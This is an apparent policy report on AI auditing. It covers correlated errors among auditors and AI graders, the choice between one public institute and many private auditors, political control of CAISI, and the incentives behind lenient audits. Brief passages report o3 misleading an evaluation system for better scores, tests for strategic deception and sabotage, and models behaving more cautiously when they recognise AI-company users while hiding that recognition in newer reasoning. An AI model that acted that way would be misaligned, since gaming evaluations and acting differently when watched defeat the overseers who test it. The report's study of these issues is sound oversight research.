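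### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Nobody appears to have measured whether AI auditors err independently, but software engineers have studied a similar question since the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions. If the outputs differ, it uses the majority's answer. This makes the system much more reliable if the versions fail independently, because two versions will then rarely fail on the same input.

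In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same written requirements and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

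Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further tests. Six programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 tests on which two or more programs failed.

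About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. For example, more than one student made a mistake in checking whether three points lay on a straight line. A programmer can check this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line, but these students remembered only one of the two cases.

In the preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both universities, so the faults did not come from a single teacher or course. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also raise the possibility that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

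The second explanation would be bad news for auditors. Developers test their own models before outsiders see them and presumably fix much of what they find. If auditors use similar methods, they will all tend to miss the flaws that remain.

Small programs written by students are only loosely comparable to tests of AI models. An auditor misses many flaws, whereas most of these programs failed less than once in a thousand tests. Extra versions may still be useful, but Knight and Leveson concluded that they may help less than the theory predicts, and that engineers should not rely on chance to make them different. They point out that hardware designers look for ways supposedly separate parts could fail together, and change the design to prevent it. A core could do the same with auditors by requiring some of them to use unusual methods.

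### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. It used 23 models in five coding tools and three programming languages, which gave 69 combinations. Forty-eight of these produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests.

The programs again failed together more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, on 429 of the million tests instead of about 115. Most of the mistakes involved two of the program's 15 conditions, which both required the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger when the points are nearly in line.

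Using tools from different companies helped only a little. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 65% of pairs from the same tool failed exactly the same tests, compared with 55% of pairs from different tools.

Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 tests on average and a group of three that used the majority's answer failed 131. Most of this improvement came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests and the worst group of three failed 419, so the vote removed errors that only one member made but not those that two shared.

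In a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement they would have expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the figure was below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions. By analogy, five auditors who put different questions to the same AI assistant may get less variety than they expect.

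### AI models that grade other models

This matters for auditors because they often use an AI model to grade a test's answers when there are too many for people to read. If five auditors design different tests but use the same grader, they could all miss a dangerous answer that the grader labels harmless.

They could choose graders from different companies, but these also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had chosen among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even if different companies had made them.

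Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much such errors reduce the value of a panel. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding, for example, whether one sentence followed from the other. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The number of independent judges to which the panel was equivalent is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

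where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the result is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. These items are the closest thing in the study to a shared blind spot. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best judge was more accurate than the panel.

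Some of the agreement may reflect the questions Kohli used. The data set is designed for studying disagreement among people, so a model that disagrees with the majority may have found another reasonable interpretation. But the models were also equivalent to about two independent judges on a separate task, in which they chose the better of two answers. Human annotators did better, equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges on the three sets of sentence questions.

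If the five small auditors' misses were as closely correlated as these judges' errors, the auditors would together find only about half of the flaws. The share would be 45% if the correlation came from a blind spot, and 52% under a common statistical model in which flaws vary gradually in difficulty. In the example at the start, the institute overtook the small auditors at a correlation of only 0.08, so auditors have to be much more independent than Kohli's judges to find more than the institute. They may well be that independent, since they employ people and do more than grade answers.

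AI graders can also favour models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) had nine models mark other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. One grader, from Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Meta model's. Yet when both models took the same questions as a multiple-choice test, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Meta model scored 51%. The bias extended to similar models from other families. An auditor who uses one of a developer's models to grade another may therefore miss weaknesses that the two share.

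Most of the models in these studies are outdated, and individual graders have improved. But Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Auditors using better graders could therefore have fewer blind spots but share more of those that remain.

### How varied today's auditors are

Leading auditors do not all look for the same things, even when they study the same problem. METR and Apollo Research both tested OpenAI's o3 model when it came out in 2025, and both studied models that mislead people. The Decoder reported that METR found o3 willing to mislead an evaluation system to get better results, while Apollo tested o3 for strategic deception and sabotage.

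Developers see some value in this variety. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's explanation that "no single research team can explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas alone". In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them credible partners. Goodfire specialises in examining models' internal workings, which could reveal a flaw that does not appear in their answers.

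However, one auditor may work for several developers. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Using one team makes it easier to compare the companies, but a weakness in that team's methods would affect every company's results.

Auditors may also share an idea of what a test should measure. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) quotes Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, as saying that evaluations "all lean into that performance-only view of the world". He said many fail to measure how often models write insecure software or how much their answers vary. Booz Allen sells evaluations, so it has an interest in finding fault with others, but his complaint is specific enough to check.

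A law could also create a blind spot if it required every auditor to check the same narrow list of dangers, because hiring more auditors would not extend the list. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important sources of risk and the harms that most affect people. Its example is New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

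### The dispute over shared backgrounds

In September 2026, Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had also criticized people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has long funded work on risks from AI.

Curi described two personal connections. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was married to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

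METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at leading developers are well suited to evaluating models. Knowing how a company trains its models can help an auditor look in the right places, but staff with the same background may also overlook the same things.

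Two months later, Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, examined the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of 12 research organisations. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that fund many of the evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR had earlier been a founding adviser to Transluce. Both organisations are among OpenAI's four assessors.

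Members of the project pointed Bak-Coleman to the forum's written standard for independence. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard leaves large gaps because it does not cover recent employment at a developer, is too lenient about family and friends, and lets an evaluator's donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

The dispute mixes two kinds of independence. Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with independence from developers, without which the public may not trust an auditor's report. Coverage depends on whether auditors are independent of one another. Five auditors with no connection to any AI company could still miss the same flaws because they learned the same methods. Auditors who share a donor could find different flaws if they specialised in different subjects.

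Shared donors and former colleagues are therefore a reason to check whether the auditors' findings overlap, but cannot show how much they overlap. Bak-Coleman does not compare findings. Backgrounds alone are also an unreliable guide, since students at two distant universities made the same mistakes in the 1986 experiment.

If a common funder does narrow what auditors look for, we should see it in which subjects the auditors test. Donors worried about catastrophes may pay for many tests of whether AI systems deceive people or help make biological weapons, but few tests of whether they make biased hiring decisions. A government could correct this by paying for tests on the neglected subjects, without replacing the existing auditors.

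### What data would settle the question

Governments could find out how much auditors' findings overlap by having several small auditors test the same model without conferring. Each would send its full list of flaws to the core before seeing anyone else's. The institute would also test the model, with a budget equal to the small auditors' combined budget.

The core would first have to decide which reports described the same flaw. This is harder than matching species. In the 1986 experiment, two programs made the same mistake about straight lines, but one failed 231 tests and the other failed 37. Similarly, two auditors might report different dangerous answers that come from the same weakness in a model's training.

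The core could then compare the actual overlap with the overlap it would expect from independent auditors. Nogueira and colleagues use a formula for programs that also works here:

E = F₁F₂ / T

F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of flaws that the two auditors find, T is the total number of flaws, and E is the number of flaws that both would be expected to find by chance. If each auditor finds 25 of 100 flaws, E is 6.25. A clearly larger overlap would suggest that the auditors tend to find, and miss, the same flaws.

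Nobody knows T for a real model, but it could be estimated the way ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked. For two auditors' lists of flaws, the estimate would be F₁F₂ divided by the actual overlap. But in the example with the blind spot, the expected overlap is 7.8, which gives an estimate of 80 flaws instead of 100. The method misses the 20 flaws that neither auditor can see.

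To measure a shared blind spot, researchers would need a model whose flaws they already knew. They could train one with, say, 300 deliberate flaws of many kinds and ask both the small auditors and the institute to find them. In the earlier example, five independent auditors would miss about 71 of the 300, and five that shared the blind spot would miss about 97. Chance would usually shift either number by only seven or eight, so researchers could tell the two cases apart with 300 flaws, but not with 30.

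Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident. Researchers could check this against real incidents. Whenever a serious flaw was discovered after a model's release, the core would look up which auditors had tested the model and whether any had reported the flaw. If all of them had missed it, that would be evidence of a shared blind spot, particularly if they had used the same method or grader.

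These comparisons need results for each flaw, since two auditors who each report 25 flaws may have found the same 25 or 50 different ones. Goel and colleagues similarly ask AI developers to publish a model's answer to every test question, not just its overall score. The core would need to receive details that could help an attacker, but it would not have to publish them.

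## What only a large institute can do, and how it can fail

Some mammals of eastern North America need about 5,000 square kilometres of habitat. Fifty scattered reserves of 100 square kilometres each would not sustain them, although the total area is the same. Some AI evaluations may also have a minimum scale, meaning that one team can do them with a given budget but several teams dividing that budget cannot.

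Small teams that each find a few flaws may find many between them, but teams below a minimum scale find none, no matter how many teams there are.

The tasks most likely to require a large institute are tests that need classified knowledge of weapons or cyber operations, secure buildings, a lot of computing power, or long trials of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps). Using legal power to demand access from an unwilling developer may also require one.

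### What other industries leave to the state

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the auditing in nine industries. Eight of the cases are American: the certification of aircraft, radio devices and medical software; the accounts of listed companies; the risks of financial securities; and cyber security at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. The ninth is the European Union's oversight of large online platforms.

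The researchers rated each industry on seven factors:

- how uncertain its risks are
- how much harm it could do to outsiders
- how much attention the public pays to it
- how large and concentrated its market is
- how costly it is to check a company's claims
- how sensitive the necessary information is
- how rare the necessary skills are

Some of the measures are crude, such as the number of Google News results for public attention and salaries for the rarity of skills.

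Public bodies did more of the auditing themselves where the risks were serious or uncertain, the checks were costly, the information was sensitive and there were few companies to audit. Nuclear cyber security and aviation are examples. Radio devices are less dangerous and far more numerous, so private parties do most of the auditing.

For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in evaluating critical risks, such as those to national security, when the work requires sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. They would have private firms, under public oversight, run standard tests that need only a model's answers and do most audits of company governance and security.

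The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well those auditors perform. Stein and colleagues assume that auditing works best when the type of auditor suits the industry's risks, and they acknowledge that politics and history also shape these systems. Their reasons for involving the state are mostly independence and secrecy, neither of which requires a large organisation. They also consider outside specialists appointed by a public body suitable for critical audits. The study therefore supports public control of the most sensitive tests more strongly than it supports putting them all in one institute.

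Their staffing estimate comes closer to a claim about size. They scaled the staff of comparable regulators to an American AI industry worth $25 billion a year and concluded that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of auditing staff. They call this a rough first approximation. The industry has grown a great deal since, so the same method would now give a higher figure, though a larger industry may not need proportionally more audits.

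Two years later, neither of the main government institutes clearly reaches that level. The British institute has just over 100 technical staff, who also do research unrelated to audits, and CAISI's budget would pay for about 40 people. The $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act could bring CAISI into that range.

Stein and colleagues also estimate that some audits need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat. At a dozen people per threat, an auditor with ten staff could barely cover one, while an institute with 100 could cover about eight. Ten small auditors could still match the institute if each specialised.

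### Whether small auditors can reach the minimum

Classified work excludes most private auditors today, and until recently it partly excluded CAISI. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) put CAISI in charge of "unclassified evaluations" and required it to coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that CAISI's newer agreements with developers provide for tests in classified environments. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* adds that developers supply versions with weaker safeguards, so testers can see what a model could do if someone got past its refusals.

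None of this requires a large staff. Governments grant security clearances to individuals, including employees of private contractors. A ten-person firm might struggle to pay for a secure building, but a core could own one and let several auditors take turns using it. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement on the developer's premises. Only part of the auditing team would see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement.

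Computing power looks more like a true minimum requirement. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* describes a simulated cyber attack called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If five auditors had six million tokens each, all five would report that the model had failed, and their reports would mislead readers about what it could do with more computing power.

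But 30 million tokens are cheap. According to the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Most of the expense comes from repeating many tasks. At $10 a run, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $10,000, which a firm with ten employees could afford. Irregular, a private evaluator, tested models with similarly large budgets alongside the institute and paid up to $20 a run for most hard tasks. A small auditor that misses these abilities today has probably set its token limit too low.

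Longer tasks could change this, because the institute estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens for work that would take a person a week. If the most expensive run above used its full 50 million tokens, a million tokens cost about $1.20, so one attempt with five billion would cost $6,000. Testing a single model with a thousand attempts would cost $6 million, more than twice the yearly budget of a ten-person firm at $250,000 per employee. An institute with £66 million a year could pay for that, but not for every new model.

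Falling prices may make such tests affordable for small auditors too. The evidence also comes mainly from cyber security and software, and on a set of health questions, extra computing power stopped improving results before the usual budget ran out.

Some audits need a wide range of skills. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, argued in an interview that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team (Krywko, 2026, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). That would be hard for an auditor with ten staff. Brundage and colleagues propose that small auditors form consortia or hire specialists. The AI Security Institute also gives away testing software, including the Inspect toolkit, so that others don't have to build everything themselves, but auditors who use the same software may miss the same problems.

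Legal power does not depend on size either, since even the British institute cannot compel a developer to submit a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a firm of ten people could carry out an assessment that the law required the developer to undergo.

Small auditors would therefore have the most trouble paying for week-long tests. To meet most of the other requirements, they would need permission to use what a government already has.

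### Keeping up with new models

Large institutes also struggle to keep pace with AI. The AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth in a year. An institute that took a year to build a set of tests might find the hardest ones had become easy.

Something similar happened to the British institute. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its test suites, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, they would have succeeded so often that the institute could no longer have calculated how long a task they could handle. Developers have since released more capable models.

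Longer tasks also need more computing power. In the institute's data, the number of tokens required rises with human working time raised to a power of 0.7 to 1.0. If task length grows almost sixfold in a year, the hardest tests will need about three and a half to six times as many tokens. The minimum scale could therefore rise quickly unless prices fall just as fast.

An auditor of any size could mistake a model's caution with certain users for its normal behaviour. In August, the non-profit Transluce found that leading models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effect was small on average, but models were more cautious with users who appeared to work for AI companies. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer models no longer do.

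Brundage and colleagues warn that results can also go out of date within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. Ten auditors working separately would each have to replace their tests, whereas an institute would do it once. But if the institute fell behind, everyone who relied on it would fall behind too.

### How one institute fails

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. It stayed within NIST and kept its evaluations and voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyber attacks and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden vulnerabilities in the AI systems of America's adversaries. It was also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the body that tested American companies'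 products would now also defend those companies' interests abroad.

MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as the institute continuing its core mission under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw it as a shift from long-term risks and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

Later events gave each of them some support. CAISI kept testing and, according to The Decoder, had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time of the newer agreements. But Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing its findings on leading models' capabilities.

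The government has also kept its testing rules private. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finished a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. In September, after a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act, the administration reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project. The administration then declined to hand over key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

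An institute can fail the public while it stays open. If it keeps finding flaws but only the government hears about them, outsiders cannot easily tell it from an institute that finds nothing wrong. This failure is harder to detect than the loss of animals from a reserve, which an ecologist can see by visiting.

Political control also affects who runs the institute. Reuters relayed a report that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the two White House officials, to co-manage the centre. The invitation came about six months before the plan to move three of the centre's senior staff became public. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That is an ordinary administrative reason, but the move would put testers under officials who make the policy that the testers' findings might reflect badly on.

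A single institute also has a single budget, which a government can cut in one decision, and companies that want less scrutiny have only one department to persuade. Companies can also lobby in an institute's favour. ABC News reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. But an institute whose funding depends partly on praise from the companies it tests may hesitate to anger them.

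Relying on one method is risky even without political pressure. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the AI Security Institute would estimate that the best models can handle cyber tasks of about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours. If the institute had never raised its limit, governments that relied on it would have underestimated the models. Several auditors might not have done better, since low limits were common in the field. But an institute and a private firm both found the problem using their own tests, which made it less likely that the result was due to how one team had designed its tests.

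#### Would legal independence help?

Congress could try to protect an institute by making it an independent agency. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made this less reliable. *Loper Bright* ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. *Slaughter* concerned the President's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, whom Congress had tried to protect from political dismissal. The memo concludes that Congress should ensure federal agencies can still oversee private auditors.

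Neither decision explains CAISI's present troubles, because the centre was already part of a department under the President's control and its voluntary tests do not depend on how courts interpret a regulation. The decisions matter more for possible remedies, because a new agency might lose its independence even if Congress wrote that independence into law.

They also weaken the case for a licensing core. A President who can replace the head of a testing institute can probably replace an official who licenses auditors. Courts could also overrule that official's reading of what the law requires of auditors. Private auditors would limit the damage only if they could keep working and publishing when the core came under pressure.

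### The case for a public institute

Defenders of a public institute can point to public scrutiny, security clearances and legal mandates, which Stein and colleagues associate with public bodies. An institute also has no clients, so it cannot lose business by reporting a flaw, whereas an auditor chosen by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient if it hopes to be hired again.

Government testing can also be open. ABC News compares AI with cars, noting that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes them into walls and shares the data with the public. The secrecy around CAISI is therefore a political choice that another government could reverse.

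Citizens can also challenge a public body in ways they can't challenge a private one. Congress has asked why CAISI stopped publishing, and the Protect Democracy Project could sue for documents under a law that does not generally cover private auditors. So far, though, the public has found it hard to get answers from an institute this way.

Having no clients does less to protect an institute's independence when developers can choose whether to give it access. A developer cannot dismiss the British institute, but it can decline to submit its next model, so the institute still has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The defenders' argument would be stronger for an institute with the legal power to demand access and a duty to publish, but neither country has such an institute.

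### Losing one institute or five auditors

Suppose any organisation, whatever its size, has a 10% chance each year of closing or losing its independence. A government with a single institute then has a 10% chance each year of losing all its testing capacity.

If five equal auditors each have a 10% chance of failing in a given year, and fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. The chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Compared with a single institute that has the same 10% risk, dividing the capacity makes small losses more common and total loss extremely rare, while the average loss stays at a tenth of capacity per year.

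Now suppose the five auditors share a funder, which has an 8% chance each year of withdrawing and closing them all. Each auditor's total risk stays at 10% if it also has a 2.2% chance of failing for its own reasons when the funder stays.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least one organisation in a year | Chance of losing all in a year | Chance of losing all within ten years, without replacements |
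|---|---|---|---|
| One institute | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Five independent auditors | 41% | 0.001% | 12% |
| Five auditors with a shared funder | 18% | 8% | 57% |

The shared funder removes most of the protection. The chance of losing all five auditors in a year is almost exactly the chance that the funder withdraws, and adding more auditors would not reduce it. This is true whether the funder is a foundation or a government that pays them all from the same budget. If the funder's risk of withdrawing were 2% a year, the chance of losing all five would fall to about 2%, even if each auditor's total risk stayed at 10%.

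The third column assumes that nobody replaces a lost auditor. But former staff might start a new one, much as animals from neighbouring reserves can resettle an empty reserve. A small firm is probably easier to replace than a large institute with its own secure building, but may also be more likely to close.

A closure does less harm when the auditors' findings overlap. In the earlier example, five independent auditors each found 25% of a model's flaws and together found 76%. If one closed, the other four would still find 68%, because they would also find many of the flaws it would have reported. If each auditor instead specialised in a different subject, they might find more flaws together, but one closure would leave a whole subject untested.

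Sharing a core's secure building would create a similar weakness. If the core had a 10% chance of closing in any year, all five auditors would have at least a 10% chance of losing access to classified tests together, the same risk as with a single institute. Their other work could continue if they had separate funding. A second building, run by another department, would reduce the risk to 1% if the departments' decisions were independent. In the United States they might not be, because both departments would answer to the same President.

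## Incentives: who chooses and pays the auditor

The last calculation treated an auditor's loss of independence as an accident with a fixed yearly chance, like a fire in a reserve. But an auditor that depends on a developer for its fees may gain a great deal from a lenient report, and may give up its independence for that reason. The comparison with reserves doesn't cover this incentive, because habitats have no clients.

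Auditor shopping takes two forms. A developer can hire the auditor it expects to be most lenient, or it can commission several reports and publish the most favourable one. The first gives auditors a reason to lower their standards, because strict ones lose clients. The second gets the developer a more favourable report even if every auditor is honest. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, make the same distinction for credit ratings, calling it "catering" when agencies relax their standards to win business and "shopping" when bond issuers pick the best of several honest ratings.

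### The best of several honest reports

The economists Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp published a model of the second form in 2009. In their model, the rating agencies are honest and their errors average zero, but the published ratings are too favourable because issuers choose which ones to publish.

A simple version shows how large the effect can be. Each auditor gives an AI model a safety score equal to the true score plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of an error. A developer that commissions n scores and publishes the highest then overstates the model's safety, on average, by

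E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

standard deviations. Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of errors below x. The formula adds up the cases in which one auditor's error is x and the other n − 1 errors are all smaller.

The table applies this to different numbers of auditors. Its last two columns concern an unsafe model, whose true score is one standard deviation below the pass mark.

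| Auditors | Average overstatement if the developer publishes the best score | Chance that the unsafe model passes on its best score | Chance that it passes on the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% | 0.1% |

More auditors make matters worse if the developer selects the report, and better if a core receives all the scores and averages them.

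Auditors who differ more also find more flaws between them when somebody pools their reports, but they give a developer a wider range of scores to choose from when nobody does. If the auditors' errors have a correlation of ρ, the overstatement in the best score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At 0.39, the correlation Kohli measured among AI judges, the best of five scores is too high by 0.91 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 if the errors were independent.

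Becker and Milbourn (2011) note in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that Skreta and Veldkamp's model predicts more ratings shopping as the rated assets become more complex. Agencies tend to agree about a simple bond, so its issuer gains little from a second opinion. Evaluating an AI model is probably more like rating a complex asset, since auditors do not yet agree on what to test or how.

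Disclosure can remove this bias. Griffin and colleagues cite theoretical work in which shopping does no harm if investors know how many ratings the issuer requested. A reader who knows that a developer commissioned five scores can subtract 1.16 standard deviations from the published score. Before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, an American bank could pay a small fee to cancel a rating contract and hide an unwelcome result.

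A government could make developers register every audit before it starts. It could also have each auditor send its report to the core and the developer at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act would require of IVOs. Neither rule would help if the auditor had already softened its report to win the next contract.

### Garages with more competitors pass more cars

American states that inspect cars have already had to choose between one public tester and many private ones. In *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, Pierce and Snyder surveyed state websites and found that 27 states license many private firms to inspect vehicles, 11 run the test centres themselves, one does both, and one licenses a private monopoly.

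New York uses private garages to test vehicle emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 of them. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which probably explains the leniency. Drivers want a pass, and a false pass mostly harms other people, who breathe the exhaust.

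Pierce and Snyder describe ways an inspector can produce a false pass, such as testing a borderline car repeatedly until it seems to pass or testing a cleaner car in its place. An AI auditor could use the first method without obviously breaking a rule. A model's answers vary between runs, so the auditor could repeat a borderline test and report only the best run.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* reports an association, not an experimental result. But the incentive to please clients may be stronger for AI auditors than for garages. A garage can lose one of its many customers without much harm, while an auditor whose possible clients are half a dozen large developers cannot easily do without any of them.

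The paper also argues that competition is especially likely to encourage illegal leniency when rules restrict competition on price. If every garage must charge about the same, leniency is one of the few ways left to attract customers. A government that fixed the fee for AI audits but let developers choose the auditor could therefore make the problem worse.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

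Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, long dominated the rating of corporate bonds. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but by the early 1970s most of the fees came from the companies that issued the bonds. Becker and Milbourn cite an observation that this change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying, which made it easy to read a rating without paying for it. Anyone can also read a published AI audit for free, so the developer is the easiest party to charge.

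A third agency, Fitch, issued less than a tenth of the bond ratings in the median industry in 1997 and about a third in 2007. Its share grew faster in some industries than in others. In real estate, for example, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, while in air, water and road transport it rose from 12% to 15%. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to test whether competition changed the ratings that Moody's and S&P gave.

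Where Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, about one firm in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. When the researchers compared each firm with itself over time and allowed for changes in its finances, the figure was about one in nine. The effect was stronger among firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.

The ratings also became less informative. S&P sorts firms into a safer "investment grade" and a riskier "speculative grade". In one of the paper's analyses, speculative firms were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade firms to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

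Companies could not have produced this result by hiding bad ratings, because Moody's and S&P rate nearly all publicly issued corporate bonds in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think it more likely that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An invented example shows how this could work for an AI auditor:

- A good name will bring the auditor $10 million in future profits, and a lenient report has a one in five chance of coming to light and destroying that name. Leniency therefore costs $2 million on average, and the auditor turns down a lenient contract worth $1.5 million.
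- New competitors halve the future profits. Leniency now costs only $1 million on average, and the same contract is worth taking.

Reputation also works slowly when mistakes take years to show, as they do for a bond that matures in two decades. In AI, users may find a way around a model's safeguards within days of its release, but a flaw that matters only in a rare catastrophe could stay hidden for years. An auditor's reputation would then give the least protection against some of the most serious flaws.

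Economists dispute the result for corporate bonds. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries.

#### Two agencies, one answer

The evidence on leniency is more direct for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities that banks built from pools of loans and bonds and sold in slices. The safest slices, which the agencies rated AAA, were paid first, but many lost money in the financial crisis that began in 2007.

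Griffin and colleagues examined 2,790 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). If both rating agencies had kept to their standards, slices that both rated AAA should have been safer than slices with only one AAA rating. Investors believed they were safer and accepted lower interest on them, but the slices with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one.

The researchers could compare the two agencies' assumptions for 716 of the CDOs. The agencies' figures for how likely the underlying loans were to default together differed by 57% on average. Yet when both agencies rated a slice and at least one gave it AAA, they agreed on AAA for 96% of the money involved.

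The agencies had reached agreement by exceeding the limits set by their own models. When Moody's assumptions justified an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P typically made the slice 7% larger than its model allowed. When S&P's assumptions were more generous, Moody's added 3.5%. These adjustments predicted later downgrades, so they probably did not reflect information the models had missed.

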